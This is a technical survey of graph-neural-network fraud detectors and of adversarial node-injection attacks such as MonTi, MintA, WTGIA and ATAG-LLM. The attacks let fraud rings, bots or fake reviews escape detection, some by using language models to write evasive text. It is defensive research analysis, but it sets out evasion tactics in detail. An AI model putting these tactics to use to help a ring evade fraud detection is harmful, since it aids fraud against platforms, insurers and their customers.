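### BWGNN

Sometimes the best evidence of fraud is that a node differs from its neighbours, and averaging hides that difference. *Rethinking Graph Neural Networks for Anomaly Detection* (2022) applies signal processing to this problem, treating a feature's values across the graph as a signal. The signal has a low frequency where linked nodes have similar values and a high frequency where their values differ sharply. Averaging over neighbours preserves the low frequencies and suppresses the high ones.

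"Rethinking Graph Neural Networks for Anomaly Detection" found that anomalous nodes shift the signal's energy, or amount of variation, towards higher frequencies. Its detector, BWGNN, takes a graph, node features and known labels, and passes the features through several filters that each preserve a different band of frequencies. A classifier then scores each node from the filtered features. If a node scored 0.8 has only honest neighbours scored 0.1, the neighbourhood average of 0.1 makes the node look honest, but a filter that subtracts this average from the node's own score returns 0.7. Adding more such neighbours does not reduce that difference.

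However, fraud does not always shift energy upwards. In the Amazon data, *Modeling Spectral Energy Shifts in Spatio-Temporal Graph Anomaly Detection* (2026) found lower energy for fraudulent nodes in 12 of the 25 features. A fraudulent node linked mainly to accomplices may also differ little from its neighbours, so its high-frequency signal would be weak.

### Detectors assisted by language models

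More recent detectors add a large language model to a GNN. Scoring every node with the language model is slow and expensive, so many researchers use it to prepare extra inputs for the GNN instead.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Find Fraudsters?*, asked GPT-4 for short descriptions of the types of node, such as fraudulent and honest reviews, and of the relations between them. Their system, MLED, converts these descriptions into lists of numbers and adds them to each node's representation. It uses the same descriptions throughout but weights them differently for each node. GPT-4 is not given the individual reviews, which keeps the cost low and avoids the need for private text, but prevents it from detecting a suspicious phrase in a particular review.

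Huang and colleagues added MLED to six detectors and tested them after training on 1% of the nodes. The four datasets were YelpChi, Amazon, a network of financial transactions (T-Finance) and a social network (T-Social). The table gives the AUPRC of ConsisGAD, a GNN designed for data with few labels.

| Dataset | ConsisGAD | ConsisGAD with MLED |
|---|---:|---:|
| YelpChi | 47.3 | 51.4 |
| Amazon | 83.3 | 84.8 |
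| T-Finance | 86.6 | 87.9 |
| T-Social | 58.4 | 60.2 |

GAGA improved less on YelpChi, from 32.0 to 33.4. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from GPT-4's knowledge. The sample prompt that Huang and colleagues published for YelpChi swaps the names of the same-rating and same-month relations, and GPT-4's answer repeats the mistake. If the experiments used this prompt, some of the gain may come from MLED's extra trainable weights.

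*L2IR* (Guo, Weng and colleagues, 2026) gives the reviews themselves to a language model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model first writes a profile of each user from their review history, with two fraudulent and two honest users with similar histories included in the prompt for comparison. A preliminary GNN then scores all the users, and L2IR looks for links between a user scored above 0.8 and one scored below 0.2. The language model examines the 4,000 links with the largest score gaps and classifies each as useful evidence of fraud or a misleading connection.

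A text encoder turns the profiles and reports into numbers, which the final GNN receives along with the users' ordinary features. L2IR then adds the GNN's most confident predictions to the training labels and retrains it, for up to three rounds. The language model finishes running before this training begins and examines only about 0.1% of the links.

Guo and colleagues tested L2IR on the Amazon reviewers and on 12,024 people who had reviewed New York restaurants on Yelp. On Amazon, 7.9% of a fraudulent user's neighbours were also fraudulent, compared with 6.9% of all users. On Yelp, the figures were 9.6% and 12.0%. Links formed at random would produce similar shares of fraudulent neighbours, though the team interprets the low shares as heavy camouflage.

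With 10% of the users labelled, combining L2IR with CARE-GNN raised the AUPRC from 57.7 to 60.9 on Yelp and from 83.9 to 87.5 on Amazon. The advantage over other detectors shrank with more labels. With 40% labelled on Yelp, PMP scored 71.0 without a language model, while L2IR scored 69.9.

The team also removed half the fraud labels and added L2IR to nine existing detectors, this time with Qwen3-8B as the language model. AUPRC rose by an average of 5.5 points on Yelp and 2.6 on Amazon. BWGNN improved most on Yelp, from 54.4 to 68.0, but reached only 60.2 without the reports on suspicious links. This is good evidence that reading both users' histories helps, at least when the platform has enough text from each.

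### When accomplices design the disguise together

Most of these detectors are designed for fraudsters who camouflage themselves individually, by rewording a review or linking to existing honest users. FRAUDAR is a partial exception, since it measures a whole block and allows for an attacker who knows the algorithm. A ring can also create new accounts and design their features to protect particular members. Choi and colleagues say they were the first to study how adversarial attacks affect CARE-GNN, PC-GNN and GAGA.

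A similarity filter could even help such a ring. Suppose the target node is the well-written review, whose own score is 0.3, and its original neighbours are the four accomplices and one honest review. The ring adds five attack nodes whose features also give them a score of 0.3. If CARE-GNN keeps the most similar half of the ten neighbours, it keeps only the five attack nodes, so the neighbourhood average and the combined score are both 0.3. Without the filter, the average would be (3.7 + 1.5) / 10 = 0.52 and the combined score 0.41. The filter helps the ring because it removes the accomplices, whose high scores were the main evidence against the review.

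CARE-GNN's filter compares one number per node, but the GNN passes on a whole list of numbers, and two nodes with the same predicted score can have very different lists. A ring with a good surrogate model could therefore search for features that match the target's score closely enough to pass the filter but still push the final classifier towards "honest". This could work even when the target's own score is 0.8 and attack nodes need a similarly suspicious score to pass the filter.

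Similar attack nodes could also cause problems for the other designs. They would reduce the contrast between the target and its neighbours that BWGNN's high-frequency filters pick up. In GAGA, new accounts would enter the unlabelled group, which may contain all the neighbours if the ring is new. L2IR's language model would still profile the new accounts, but it would not examine their links to a target with a similar score, because it checks only links between users whose scores differ widely.

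## How a ring attacks the detector as a group

A ring can protect several members with the same attack nodes. In the earlier example, five attack nodes, each scored 0.1, lowered the combined score of a well-written fake review from 0.52 to 0.36. A ring with five target nodes would need 25 attack nodes if each target had its own five. If the targets share five attack nodes instead, each still gains five honest-looking neighbours. The ring needs 25 links either way, but with sharing it needs 20 fewer accounts, reviews or claims.

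Sharing helps even more when the targets are neighbours. Suppose the five reviews all link to one another, and each also links to one honest review scored 0.1. An accomplice whose own score is 0.9 has a neighbourhood average of (3 × 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.1) / 5 = 0.62 and a combined score of 0.76. The five attack nodes lower the average to (3.1 + 0.5) / 10 = 0.36 and the combined score to 0.63. That is still above the 0.5 cutoff, but in the second round of message passing the accomplice sends the other members 0.63 instead of 0.76.

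Linking to the targets also raises the attack nodes' own suspicion scores. An attack node that links only to the five targets has a neighbourhood average of 3.9 / 5 = 0.78, so after one round its score rises from 0.1 to 0.44. If it also links to 15 honest reviews scored 0.1, the average is 0.27 and its score rises only to 0.19. A ring therefore benefits from links to honest reviews as well as to its own members, and the best links for one attack node depend on what the others do.

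Choi and colleagues built MonTi, an attack program that plans all the attack nodes and their links together. Most earlier programs planned them one at a time.

### Earlier injection attacks

The simplest injection attack adds one node. Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, trained a network called G-NIA to generate an attack node's features and then choose its links. On a graph of Reddit posts, one attack node with one link made a GCN misclassify 99.9% of the targets, up from 8% without an attack. This was easier than hiding fraud because the posts had about four neighbours each and belonged to 41 communities, and any wrong community counted as a success.

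In *TDGIA*, Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021) describe a program that finds existing nodes whose position in the graph makes them useful to link to, then adjusts the features of the attack nodes, which it adds in sequence. They also prove that for every model whose predictions depend on the links but not on the order in which the nodes are listed, there is some graph in which adding nodes changes a prediction. The proof covers decision trees with neighbourhood averages as well as GNNs, but does not establish how many nodes an attacker would need in a particular graph.

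Wang, Hao and colleagues (2021) showed in *Cluster Attack* that an attack succeeds less often when the same number of attack nodes must cover more targets. Their program estimates which features would make an attack node most harmful to each target, groups targets that are vulnerable to similar features, and assigns one attack node to each group. In tests on Cora, a network of scientific papers, with four attack nodes and one link per target, the attack succeeded for 99% of targets when there were three targets, 93% when there were five and 72% when there were ten. The program learned the vulnerabilities by querying the victim model for predictions. Ten targets required about 20,000 queries in the main test, though the attack still worked well with 40% of that number.

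The fourth program, G2A2C, comes from *Let Graph be the Go Board* (2022). It uses reinforcement learning to improve its attacks by trial and error, so it does not need a surrogate model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the score.

Choi and colleagues had to adapt all four programs before comparing them with MonTi. They extended G-NIA to add several nodes and G2A2C to protect several targets, and they replaced Cluster Attack's queries with gradients from a surrogate model. MonTi therefore did better partly because the other programs were designed for different tasks.

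### Was MonTi the first group attack?

Choi and colleagues say their work is the first to study adversarial attacks on GNN-based fraud detectors, and the first to study injection attacks that protect organised groups of targets. Some earlier work is closely related.

Nazzal, Khalil and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Instance Adversarial Attack on GNN-Based Malicious Domain Detection*, studied criminals who own many internet domains and want to keep as many as possible off a blocklist. The detector is a GNN that links domains with, for example, similar names or the same internet address. The team applied a standard single-target attack to 100 domains, one after another. The attack worked more than 80% of the time on a single domain, but its success rate fell sharply as the number of attacked domains grew, because a change that disguises one domain can make its neighbours easier to detect.

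Their own attack, MintA, chooses each change for its effect on both the domain and its neighbours:

$$\Delta x_i^{*} = \arg\max_{\Delta x_i} \; \alpha\, \Delta L_i + \beta \sum_{j \in N(i)} \frac{\Delta L_j}{d_j}$$

Here $\Delta x_i$ is the change to the features of domain *i*, and $\Delta L_i$ is the resulting increase in the surrogate model's error on that domain. The sum covers the attacker's other domains *j* that link to *i*, each with $d_j$ links. α and β set the balance between the two aims.

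The attacker in this study knows only its own domains. It trains the surrogate on 600 outputs from the real detector and can change only a few features, such as the length of a domain's name or the address the domain points to. In a test on 100 connected malicious domains, the detector caught about 93 before the attack. Changing these features hid 72 of them and exposed one that the detector had missed.

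Wang (2023), in *My Brother Helps Me*, used injection against detectors of automated Twitter accounts (bots). The attack adds a new bot next to an existing one so that both escape detection. It succeeded more than 73% of the time, and the detectors flagged fewer than 13% of the new bots.

Coordinated attacks and attacks on GNNs that detect malicious accounts therefore both came before MonTi. But MintA edits nodes that the attacker already owns, and Wang's attack protects one bot at a time. Tao and colleagues did use a single attack node against groups of three targets, chosen because they were close together in the graph, but these were ordinary posts, products and papers. The claim by Choi and colleagues is still true in a narrower form, since they were the first of these teams to add nodes to protect groups of fraudulent nodes and to test the attack on detectors designed for fraud.

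### How MonTi designs an attack

MonTi is designed to minimise the number of correctly labelled targets, using at most Δ attack nodes and η links. It starts with a surrogate GNN trained on the original graph and keeps the GNN's weights fixed.

**Choosing candidates.** An attack node may link to a target, to another attack node or to a bystander. MonTi considers only bystanders within two links of a target. If there are more than 128, it gives each one a score and keeps the top 128:

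$$J(v) = \mathrm{MLP}\left(\sigma\left(\left[q_v \,\|\, m_v \,\|\, h_v \,\|\, h_T\right]\right)\right)$$

The symbol ‖ joins lists of numbers end to end, and MLP is a small neural network. The list $q_v$ is computed from the features of bystander *v*, and $m_v$ from its number of links and the number of targets it is linked to. The list $h_v$ is the surrogate's description of *v*, and $h_T$ is the average of the surrogate's descriptions of the targets.

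**Encoding the nodes.** A transformer then processes the targets, candidates and attack nodes as one sequence. Each target or candidate enters as a list of 64 numbers that combines its features, its number of links and the surrogate's description of it. The attack nodes do not exist yet, so their lists start as random numbers. MonTi also adds a learned marker for each node's type (target, candidate or attack node). Each of the transformer's six layers updates every node's list using a weighted mixture of all the lists in the sequence, so the design of one attack node can depend on the targets and the other attack nodes.

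**Generating features and links.** MonTi computes both from the transformer's final lists. If $z_i$ is the final list for attack node *i*, the features are

$$\hat{x}_i = F_i \odot (x_{\max} - x_{\min}) + x_{\min}, \qquad F_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}(W_a z_i + b_a)$$

The sigmoid function produces numbers between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The lists $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ hold the lowest and highest value of each feature in the original graph. If a feature ranges from 0 to 50 and its entry in $F_i$ is 0.3, the attack node gets a value of 15. Each feature therefore stays within its observed range, but the combination may not occur in any real node. MonTi sets the highest-scoring yes-or-no features to "yes", up to the average number of "yes" features in existing nodes.

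To choose the links, MonTi converts every final list into a second list $r = W_e z + b_e$ and scores each possible link by the similarity of its two ends:

$$e_{ij} = \frac{r_i \cdot r_j}{\lVert r_i \rVert \, \lVert r_j \rVert}$$

MonTi first links each attack node to one of the targets. It then assigns the remaining η − Δ links to the highest-scoring pairs overall, so some attack nodes can end up with many more links than others. During training, it adds random noise to the scores so that it tries different links, and gradually reduces the noise.

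**Learning from the surrogate.** The surrogate scores the altered graph, and MonTi adjusts its own weights to reduce the loss

$$L = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \max\left(s'_{t,1} - s'_{t,0},\; 0\right)$$

where $s'_{t,1}$ and $s'_{t,0}$ are the scores of target *t* for fraud and honesty after the attack. A target with a fraud score of 2.0 and an honesty score of 1.2 adds 0.8 to the sum. Once its honesty score is the higher of the two, it adds nothing, and further training concentrates on the targets that the surrogate still catches.

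After training on one set of rings, MonTi can design an attack for a new ring without further training, while TDGIA and Cluster Attack have to solve each case from scratch. Training MonTi and running the attack on LifeIns, the medical insurance graph, took less than three minutes in total, so computing power would not be much of an obstacle for a ring.

### The budget

Choi and colleagues set the budget separately for each ring:

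$$\Delta = \max\left(\lfloor \rho \min(B, \bar{B}) + 0.5 \rfloor,\, 1\right), \qquad \eta = \Delta \times \max\left(\lfloor \min(d_T,\, \xi \bar{d}) + 0.5 \rfloor,\, 1\right)$$

*B* is the number of nodes in the ring and its immediate neighbourhood, and $\bar{B}$ is the average of *B* over all the rings in the dataset. $d_T$ is the average number of links for the ring's targets, and $\bar{d}$ is the average for all nodes in the graph. The half-brackets mean dropping the fraction, so adding 0.5 first rounds to the nearest whole number. For YelpChi, the team set ρ to 0.05 and ξ to 0.5.

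A YelpChi ring might have 400 nodes in its neighbourhood and an average of 150 links per target. The ring is smaller than average, so it may add 0.05 × 400 = 20 attack nodes. Half the graph's average of 168 links per review is 84, which is less than 150, so each attack node gets 84 links on average, for a total of 20 × 84 = 1,680 links.

Most of these links must go to other people's reviews. If the ring has five targets, its 20 attack nodes can have at most 20 × 5 = 100 links to the targets and 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 links to one another. That leaves at least 1,390 links, or 83% of the total.

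The formula is based on the idea that a ring with more neighbours probably has more resources. In YelpChi, however, most links connect reviews that give the same restaurant the same star rating, so a large neighbourhood may only mean that the ring chose a popular restaurant.

### Results on news, reviews and insurance claims

Besides YelpChi and LifeIns, the team tested MonTi on GossipCop-S, a graph of celebrity news articles. Two articles are linked if several of the same Twitter users shared both, and the graph keeps only the strongest 5% or so of these links. Each "ring" is a set of fake articles shared by one user, who may have had nothing to do with writing them. The sets overlap heavily, since there are 2,438 of them for only 3,898 fake articles.

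The insurance company's experts provided the LifeIns rings. The company asked the researchers not to publish further details, so outsiders cannot judge how closely these rings match real conspiracies.

The table shows the rings' sizes and budgets. The number of targets is averaged over the rings used in the final tests.

| Dataset | Nodes | Fraudulent nodes | Targets per ring | Attack nodes per ring | Added links per ring |
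|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GossipCop-S (articles) | 16,488 | 3,898 | 11.6 | 52 | 2,356 |
| YelpChi (reviews) | 45,900 | 6,656 | 4.9 | 25 | 2,120 |
| LifeIns (claims) | 122,792 | 1,264 | 5.5 | 19 | 130 |

In the main experiment, the attacker used a GCN as the surrogate, and the victims were CARE-GNN, PC-GNN and GAGA. The next table gives the misclassification rates in per cent. "Best earlier attack" is the highest rate among the four older programs with the same surrogate. The last column gives MonTi's rate when its surrogate had the same design as the victim but different random starting weights.

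| Dataset and victim | No attack | Best earlier attack | MonTi, GCN surrogate | MonTi, same design as victim |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GossipCop-S, CARE-GNN | 48.0 | 60.7 | 88.4 | 90.2 |
| GossipCop-S, PC-GNN | 55.6 | 66.3 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| GossipCop-S, GAGA | 21.7 | 25.8 | 41.3 | 46.9 |
| YelpChi, CARE-GNN | 29.8 | 34.8 | 55.6 | 31.9 |
| YelpChi, PC-GNN | 59.1 | 63.6 | 94.2 | 69.9 |
| YelpChi, GAGA | 28.0 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 37.7 |
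| LifeIns, CARE-GNN | 16.4 | 18.3 | 18.6 | 26.8 |
| LifeIns, PC-GNN | 16.2 | 20.1 | 19.8 | 20.6 |
| LifeIns, GAGA | 15.7 | 23.4 | 27.3 | 35.0 |

PC-GNN did worst on YelpChi. It already missed 59% of the ring reviews without an attack, and MonTi hid about 86% of the ones it had caught. The attack barely changed GAGA's results on the same graph.

The attack's gains were small relative to its budget. Against CARE-GNN on YelpChi, it used 25 new reviews to hide an average of 1.3 more reviews per ring. Against GAGA, it hid fewer than 0.1 more. On LifeIns, the attack used 19 new claims, and GAGA missed about 0.6 more fraudulent claims per ring.

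The insurance results are much weaker than those for reviews and news. MonTi added only two to four percentage points to the misclassification rates of CARE-GNN and PC-GNN, and G2A2C did slightly better than MonTi against PC-GNN. Choi and colleagues point out that LifeIns has yes-or-no features, which give an attacker less freedom than continuous ones. Its attack nodes also had about seven links each, compared with 84 on YelpChi.

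These modest results apply only to detectors designed for fraud. When the team used basic GNNs as both surrogate and victim on LifeIns, the misclassification rate rose from 28% to 99% for GCN, from 14% to 61% for GraphSAGE, and from 17% to 100% for GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Without an attack, all three ranked claims about as well as the fraud detectors, with AUCs between 0.90 and 0.93, so an insurer that chose a detector by its AUC on clean data would not notice the difference in vulnerability.

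GAGA resisted the attack best on YelpChi but was the most vulnerable of the three fraud detectors on LifeIns. Choi and colleagues attribute its general robustness to grouping neighbours by label, which keeps attack nodes out of the groups of known fraudulent and honest neighbours. GAGA may have done worse on LifeIns because a smaller share of its nodes had labels. The team trained on 40% of the nodes in YelpChi but only 10% in LifeIns, where a claim has about 15 neighbours and so perhaps one or two with labels. This is an inference, and it doesn't explain why the attack nearly doubled GAGA's misclassification rate on GossipCop-S, where the team also trained on 40% of the nodes.

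### Larger rings and bystanders

Choi and colleagues studied the effect of ring size by grouping the GossipCop-S rings by *B*, the number of nodes in the ring and its immediate neighbourhood. The table shows misclassification rates before and after an attack designed on a GCN.

| Nodes in ring and neighbourhood | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 or fewer | 48.0 → 58.7 | 54.5 → 61.6 | 16.4 → 28.0 |
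| 11 to 1,000 | 51.3 → 83.4 | 58.4 → 86.4 | 11.6 → 28.0 |
| More than 1,000 | 55.0 → 98.7 | 61.4 → 98.2 | 28.7 → 56.1 |

The team concludes that large rings are a particular threat to GNNs. But the budget formula gives every ring in the top row a single attack node and every ring in the bottom row at least 50, so the larger rings may have done better because they had more attack nodes. In separate tests, the misclassification rate rose steeply as the budget grew, then levelled off. An experiment that gave rings of different sizes the same number of attack nodes per target would separate the effect of ring size from that of the budget.

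In the top row, one attack node raised GAGA's misclassification rate by almost 12 points, which is consistent with the earlier calculation that a node with few neighbours is the easiest to disguise.

The attacks had almost no effect on the other nodes in the test sets. On YelpChi, CARE-GNN misclassified 22.89% of them before the attack and 22.86% afterwards, and on LifeIns the rates stayed the same to two decimal places. A company that monitors only the overall error rate would miss the attack.

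This average covers thousands of nodes far from any ring, so changes close to the targets might not show up in it. In the study of internet domains, Nazzal and colleagues looked only at direct neighbours of the attacker's domains. After the attack, about 11% of the neighbours that the detector had flagged escaped detection, and 10% of those it had passed were flagged. If MonTi has a similar local effect, sudden changes in the scores of neighbouring reviews could be a warning sign of an attack.

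### How much of the effect comes from careful design?

The team also replaced parts of MonTi one at a time to see how much each contributed, using GossipCop-S and a GCN surrogate.

| Version of the attack | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No attack | 48.0 | 55.6 | 21.7 |
| Features copied from random existing nodes | 78.2 | 77.8 | 25.7 |
| Random links | 79.6 | 81.4 | 39.3 |
| Random choice of candidates | 88.3 | 88.4 | 39.1 |
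| Same number of links for every attack node | 87.3 | 88.7 | 42.2 |
| Full MonTi | 88.8 | 89.9 | 43.7 |

With copied features, the attack raised CARE-GNN's misclassification rate by 30 points, compared with 41 for the full version, and so kept 74% of its effect. About three-quarters of the articles are honest, so most copied features came from honest ones. Much of the damage to CARE-GNN thus seems to come from surrounding the targets with many ordinary-looking neighbours, as in simple relation camouflage. The same seems true of PC-GNN, where the attack kept 65% of its effect with copied features. On GAGA it kept only 18%, so an attacker would need to design the features carefully.

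Letting the number of links vary, which Choi and colleagues present as an important advantage of MonTi, added less than three points for any detector. They did not report a version with both features and links chosen at random, which would show what a ring could achieve with the same budget and no optimisation.

### Why a basic surrogate sometimes works better

An attack usually works best when the surrogate resembles the victim. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) argues that attacks designed on a surrogate may transfer poorly to the victim because the two models have different decision boundaries. Most of MonTi's results fit this pattern, but two on YelpChi contradict it. CARE-GNN's misclassification rate reached 55.6% with a GCN surrogate but only 31.9% with a CARE-GNN surrogate. PC-GNN shows a similar gap.

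The GCN was also a poor fraud detector, with an AUC of 0.58 on the unaltered YelpChi graph. Before any attack, it misclassified 87% of the ring reviews. Since the loss excludes targets that the surrogate scores as honest, MonTi had relatively few left to train on.

One possible explanation, which the team did not test, is that filtering neighbours interferes with MonTi's training. MonTi improves an attack node by measuring how small changes to it would affect the targets' scores. If a CARE-GNN or PC-GNN surrogate filters out an attack node, those changes have no effect, so MonTi has no information for improving the node. A GCN uses every neighbour, so MonTi has some information for every attack node. Features designed with a GCN surrogate might then happen to pass the real detector's filter.

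This account is incomplete, because CARE-GNN and PC-GNN worked well as surrogates on GossipCop-S. Counting how many attack nodes pass the filter in each case would test this account directly. The result also shows that testing a detector with only a copy of itself as the surrogate can overstate its robustness. On YelpChi, such a test would have made CARE-GNN look almost immune.

### What the experiments assume

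The attacker sees the whole graph and some of the labels. The surrogate and victim models are also trained on the same labelled nodes, and MonTi trains on other groups of known fraudulent nodes before it attacks new ones. The experiments are therefore closer to an attack by an insider with access to the company's data than to one by an ordinary ring.

In another respect, the experiments may make the detectors look weaker than they are, because Choi and colleagues merged all the links in each graph into a single relation. In YelpChi, the informative same-user links are few and get lost among the others. A detector that kept the link types separate, as all three fraud detectors can, might be harder to fool, since an attack review could have a same-user link to a target only if the same account posted both. The team plans to extend MonTi to graphs with several relations.

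Choi and colleagues also report error rates only for the targets and the other existing nodes, not for the attack nodes. MonTi's loss includes only the targets, so an attack counts as successful even if the detector flags every node the ring added. On YelpChi, the attack nodes outnumber the targets by five to one, and an investigator who found a few of them could follow their links back to the ring. In *JANUS*, Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2025) later gave this risk more attention by designing an injection attack whose new nodes have to resemble the original graph in both their features and their pattern of links.

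## What a ring can do on a real platform, and what it gains

MonTi sets the features of its attack nodes as lists of numbers and chooses their links one by one. A real ring can't do either, because it can only take actions such as posting a review, opening an account or filing a claim, and the platform then works out the features and links from its own records.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) calls direct editing of the numbers a feature-space attack, and changing the real object a problem-space attack. The two are related by

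$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta^{*} + \eta$$

Here *z* is the real object, such as an account's record, *T* is the change the attacker makes to it, and φ is the procedure that turns the result into features. The original features are *x*, the change the attacker would ideally make to them is δ\*, and η represents the side effects. For example, posting another review to shift an account's average rating also changes its number of reviews and the time since its last one. An attacker who does not know φ usually cannot calculate η in advance.

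Feature-space attacks are still informative because a problem-space attack is possible only if a corresponding feature-space attack exists. MonTi's experiments are therefore better evidence of a detector's weaknesses than of what a ring could achieve.

### One review, many links

In YelpChi, the choice of account, restaurant, month and star rating determines all of a new review's links. Suppose a restaurant has 200 five-star reviews and received 12 reviews this month, seven of them with five stars. A ring posts a five-star review from an account that has reviewed three other restaurants. The new review gets 200 same-rating links, 12 same-month links and three same-user links. Seven reviews are linked to it by both rating and month, so the merged graph gains 208 links.

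The ring cannot link the new review to its target without linking it to the other 199 five-star reviews. It also cannot backdate a post, so a review posted in November can link to a target from March only through a shared rating or author.

MonTi's budget allowed an average of 84 links per attack review, which it placed where they helped the attack most. A real YelpChi review has about 148 same-rating links on average, so a ring would get more links than MonTi but could not choose them. Losing that choice may not protect a detector much, since MonTi with random links kept 77% of its effect on CARE-GNN on the news graph. But a platform's links aren't random either, and that experiment did not test links that follow from posting rules.

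In insurance, too, a single choice can create many links at once. If a doctor already appears on 29 claims, a 30th claim through that doctor links to all of them, including any that investigators have confirmed as fraudulent. To link its targets to honest claims instead, a ring would have to send patients to a doctor with a clean record, and that doctor would have to treat them or be deceived. The ring may also not know which shared details count as links.

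### Attack nodes that resemble their neighbours

A new node also has to resemble the nodes it links to. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, showed that injection attacks tend to fail at this. The attack programs change a node's features in whatever direction does the most damage, which makes the node less and less like its target. A simple defence is to ignore links between very dissimilar nodes.

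The team measured how well a node fits its surroundings by comparing its features with those of its neighbours:

$$h_u = \cos\left(x_u,\; \sum_{j \in N(u)} \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}}\right)$$

The features of node *u* are $x_u$, its number of links is $d_u$, and the cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. This is homophily of features, so an attacker can calculate it without knowing any labels. The team then changed the goal of the attack to

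$$\min_{G'} \; L_{\text{attack}}(G') - \frac{\lambda}{|V_{\text{in}}|} \sum_{u \in V_{\text{in}}} h_u$$

The first term falls as the victim makes more mistakes. The second rewards attack nodes for resembling their neighbours, and λ sets its weight.

The table shows how this constraint affected TDGIA, one of the earlier injection programs. The figures are the percentage accuracy of the best defence that ignores dissimilar links. Cora is a graph of scientific papers, and Computers is a graph of products, linked when customers buy them together.

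| Graph | No attack | TDGIA | TDGIA with the constraint | Graph-free network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cora | 85.7 | 83.4 | 57.0 | 61.8 |
| Computers | 93.2 | 88.3 | 74.8 | 84.1 |

The defence nearly cancelled the unconstrained attack, but under the constrained attack the defended GNN did worse than a network that used no links. The constraint weakens the attack somewhat against undefended models, so its benefit to the attacker is much smaller when averaged over all the models tested. On Computers, average accuracy fell only from 66.8% to 65.5%.

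*Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) reports that the method preserves homophily less well when features are discrete, probably because it relies on the surrogate's gradients. Insurance data often have discrete features, such as the yes-or-no features in LifeIns.

A ring can avoid the problem by using nodes that already look ordinary. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) tested an attack on news-sharing graphs that could add only real users from other graphs, with their features unchanged. Homophily hardly changed, even at a 25% budget, and it never fell below the lowest value in the training data. This matches the MonTi experiment with copied features, where most of the damage to CARE-GNN and PC-GNN remained. A similarity check therefore works well against artificial nodes but poorly against ordinary accounts that a ring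 has bought or borrowed.

### Turning numbers into readable text

A node's numerical features can resemble its neighbours' without matching any text a person could write. *Intruding with Words* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much less effective an attack becomes when its nodes need real text. It used graphs of scientific papers, where a GNN has to identify each paper's topic.

Researchers tried three methods of generating text to mislead a GNN. The first calculates the most harmful numerical features and uses a trained network to turn them back into text. The second asks GPT-3.5 for a paper that is unlike its neighbours, off topic or a mixture of topics. The third, WTGIA, marks each word in a 500-word vocabulary as 1 if it appears in the text and 0 if it does not. The program selects the words that would most mislead a surrogate GNN, and a language model writes a passage containing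 them. With an open model, the program can also block unwanted words as the model writes. After several rounds of corrections, it keeps the passage that uses the largest share of the selected words.

The table gives a GCN's accuracy on Cora. GTR is a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers, which the detector uses as features. The result for numbers alone is the best of five versions, and the text attacks all place links the same way.

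| What the attacker adds | Detector's text features | No attack | After attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Numbers without text | GTR | 87.2 | 31.1 |
| Text recovered from the numbers | GTR | 87.2 | 68.6 |
| Text written from a prompt | GTR | 87.2 | 83.9 |
| WTGIA | Word list | 86.5 | 47.8 |
| WTGIA | GTR | 87.2 | 78.0 |

The recovered text was incoherent, and the prompted text was readable but did little damage. WTGIA did much better when the attacker correctly guessed how the detector processes text. It lost about three-quarters of its effect against GTR features.

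Lei and colleagues also worked out why readability costs strength. Suppose the target uses *k* vocabulary words, all typical of its topic, and an attack text may use at most *m*. To pass a similarity check with threshold *c*, the attack text must share enough words with the target. The number of misleading words it can then contain is at most

$$\max\left(\left\lfloor m - c\sqrt{mk} \right\rfloor,\; 0\right)$$

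With *k* = 25 and *c* = 0.3, a text limited to nine vocabulary words can include four misleading ones, and a text with 49 can include 38. Longer word lists therefore allow stronger attacks in theory, but the language model left out more of the words as the list grew. On Cora and another graph of papers, the attack peaked when the list held about 10% of the vocabulary and then weakened. Requiring the text to stay on topic weakened it further. These tests used GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. Current models write far better, so keeping the text readable probably weakens the attack less now.

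The detector can also use a language model. Lei and colleagues had a language model label the papers directly, with the neighbours' texts in its prompt. On Cora, WTGIA lowered its accuracy from 78.6% to 74.8%, a much smaller drop than the GCN's. When the model read only the paper itself, the injected papers could not affect it, but its accuracy was 67.9%. On a graph of medical papers, leaving out the neighbours' texts did not reduce accuracy.

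### Language models that plan the attack

Later programs give the language model a larger role. *Navigating the Black Box* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack program, ATAG-LLM, on two graphs of Amazon products, one of history books and one of fitness equipment. The GNN under attack assigns each product to one of 12 or 13 categories. ATAG-LLM uses GPT-4o-mini to write descriptions of fake products and keeps those least similar to the target and its most influential neighbours. The attacker knows the labels of only 10% of the test products and none of the labels used to train the GNN.

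With 20 fake products per target, each with one link, ATAG-LLM changed the category of 91% of the fitness targets and 36% of the books. WTGIA changed 10% and 20%, because its surrogate had few labels to learn from. But random product descriptions on the right subject did as well as ATAG-LLM on the books, at 37%, so the effect on books seems to come from adding 20 plausible neighbours rather than from careful writing. Twenty fake products per target is also a large budget.

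*GRAPHTEXTACK* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2025) poisons the training data instead. It copies the features of real nodes, so every attack node corresponds to a possible text, and draws each node's number of links from the graph's own distribution. It then uses an evolutionary search, which generates many candidate nodes, keeps those that most disturb the victim model's predictions and occupy central positions, recombines them and repeats.

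On a graph of products, adding 5% more nodes cut accuracy from 83.5% to 69.1%. A crude attack that attached nodes to popular products cut it to 75.3%, more than half of that drop. Copying reviews also creates a new risk for the ring, because a platform can search for duplicate text, so the ring would have to paraphrase every review it copied.

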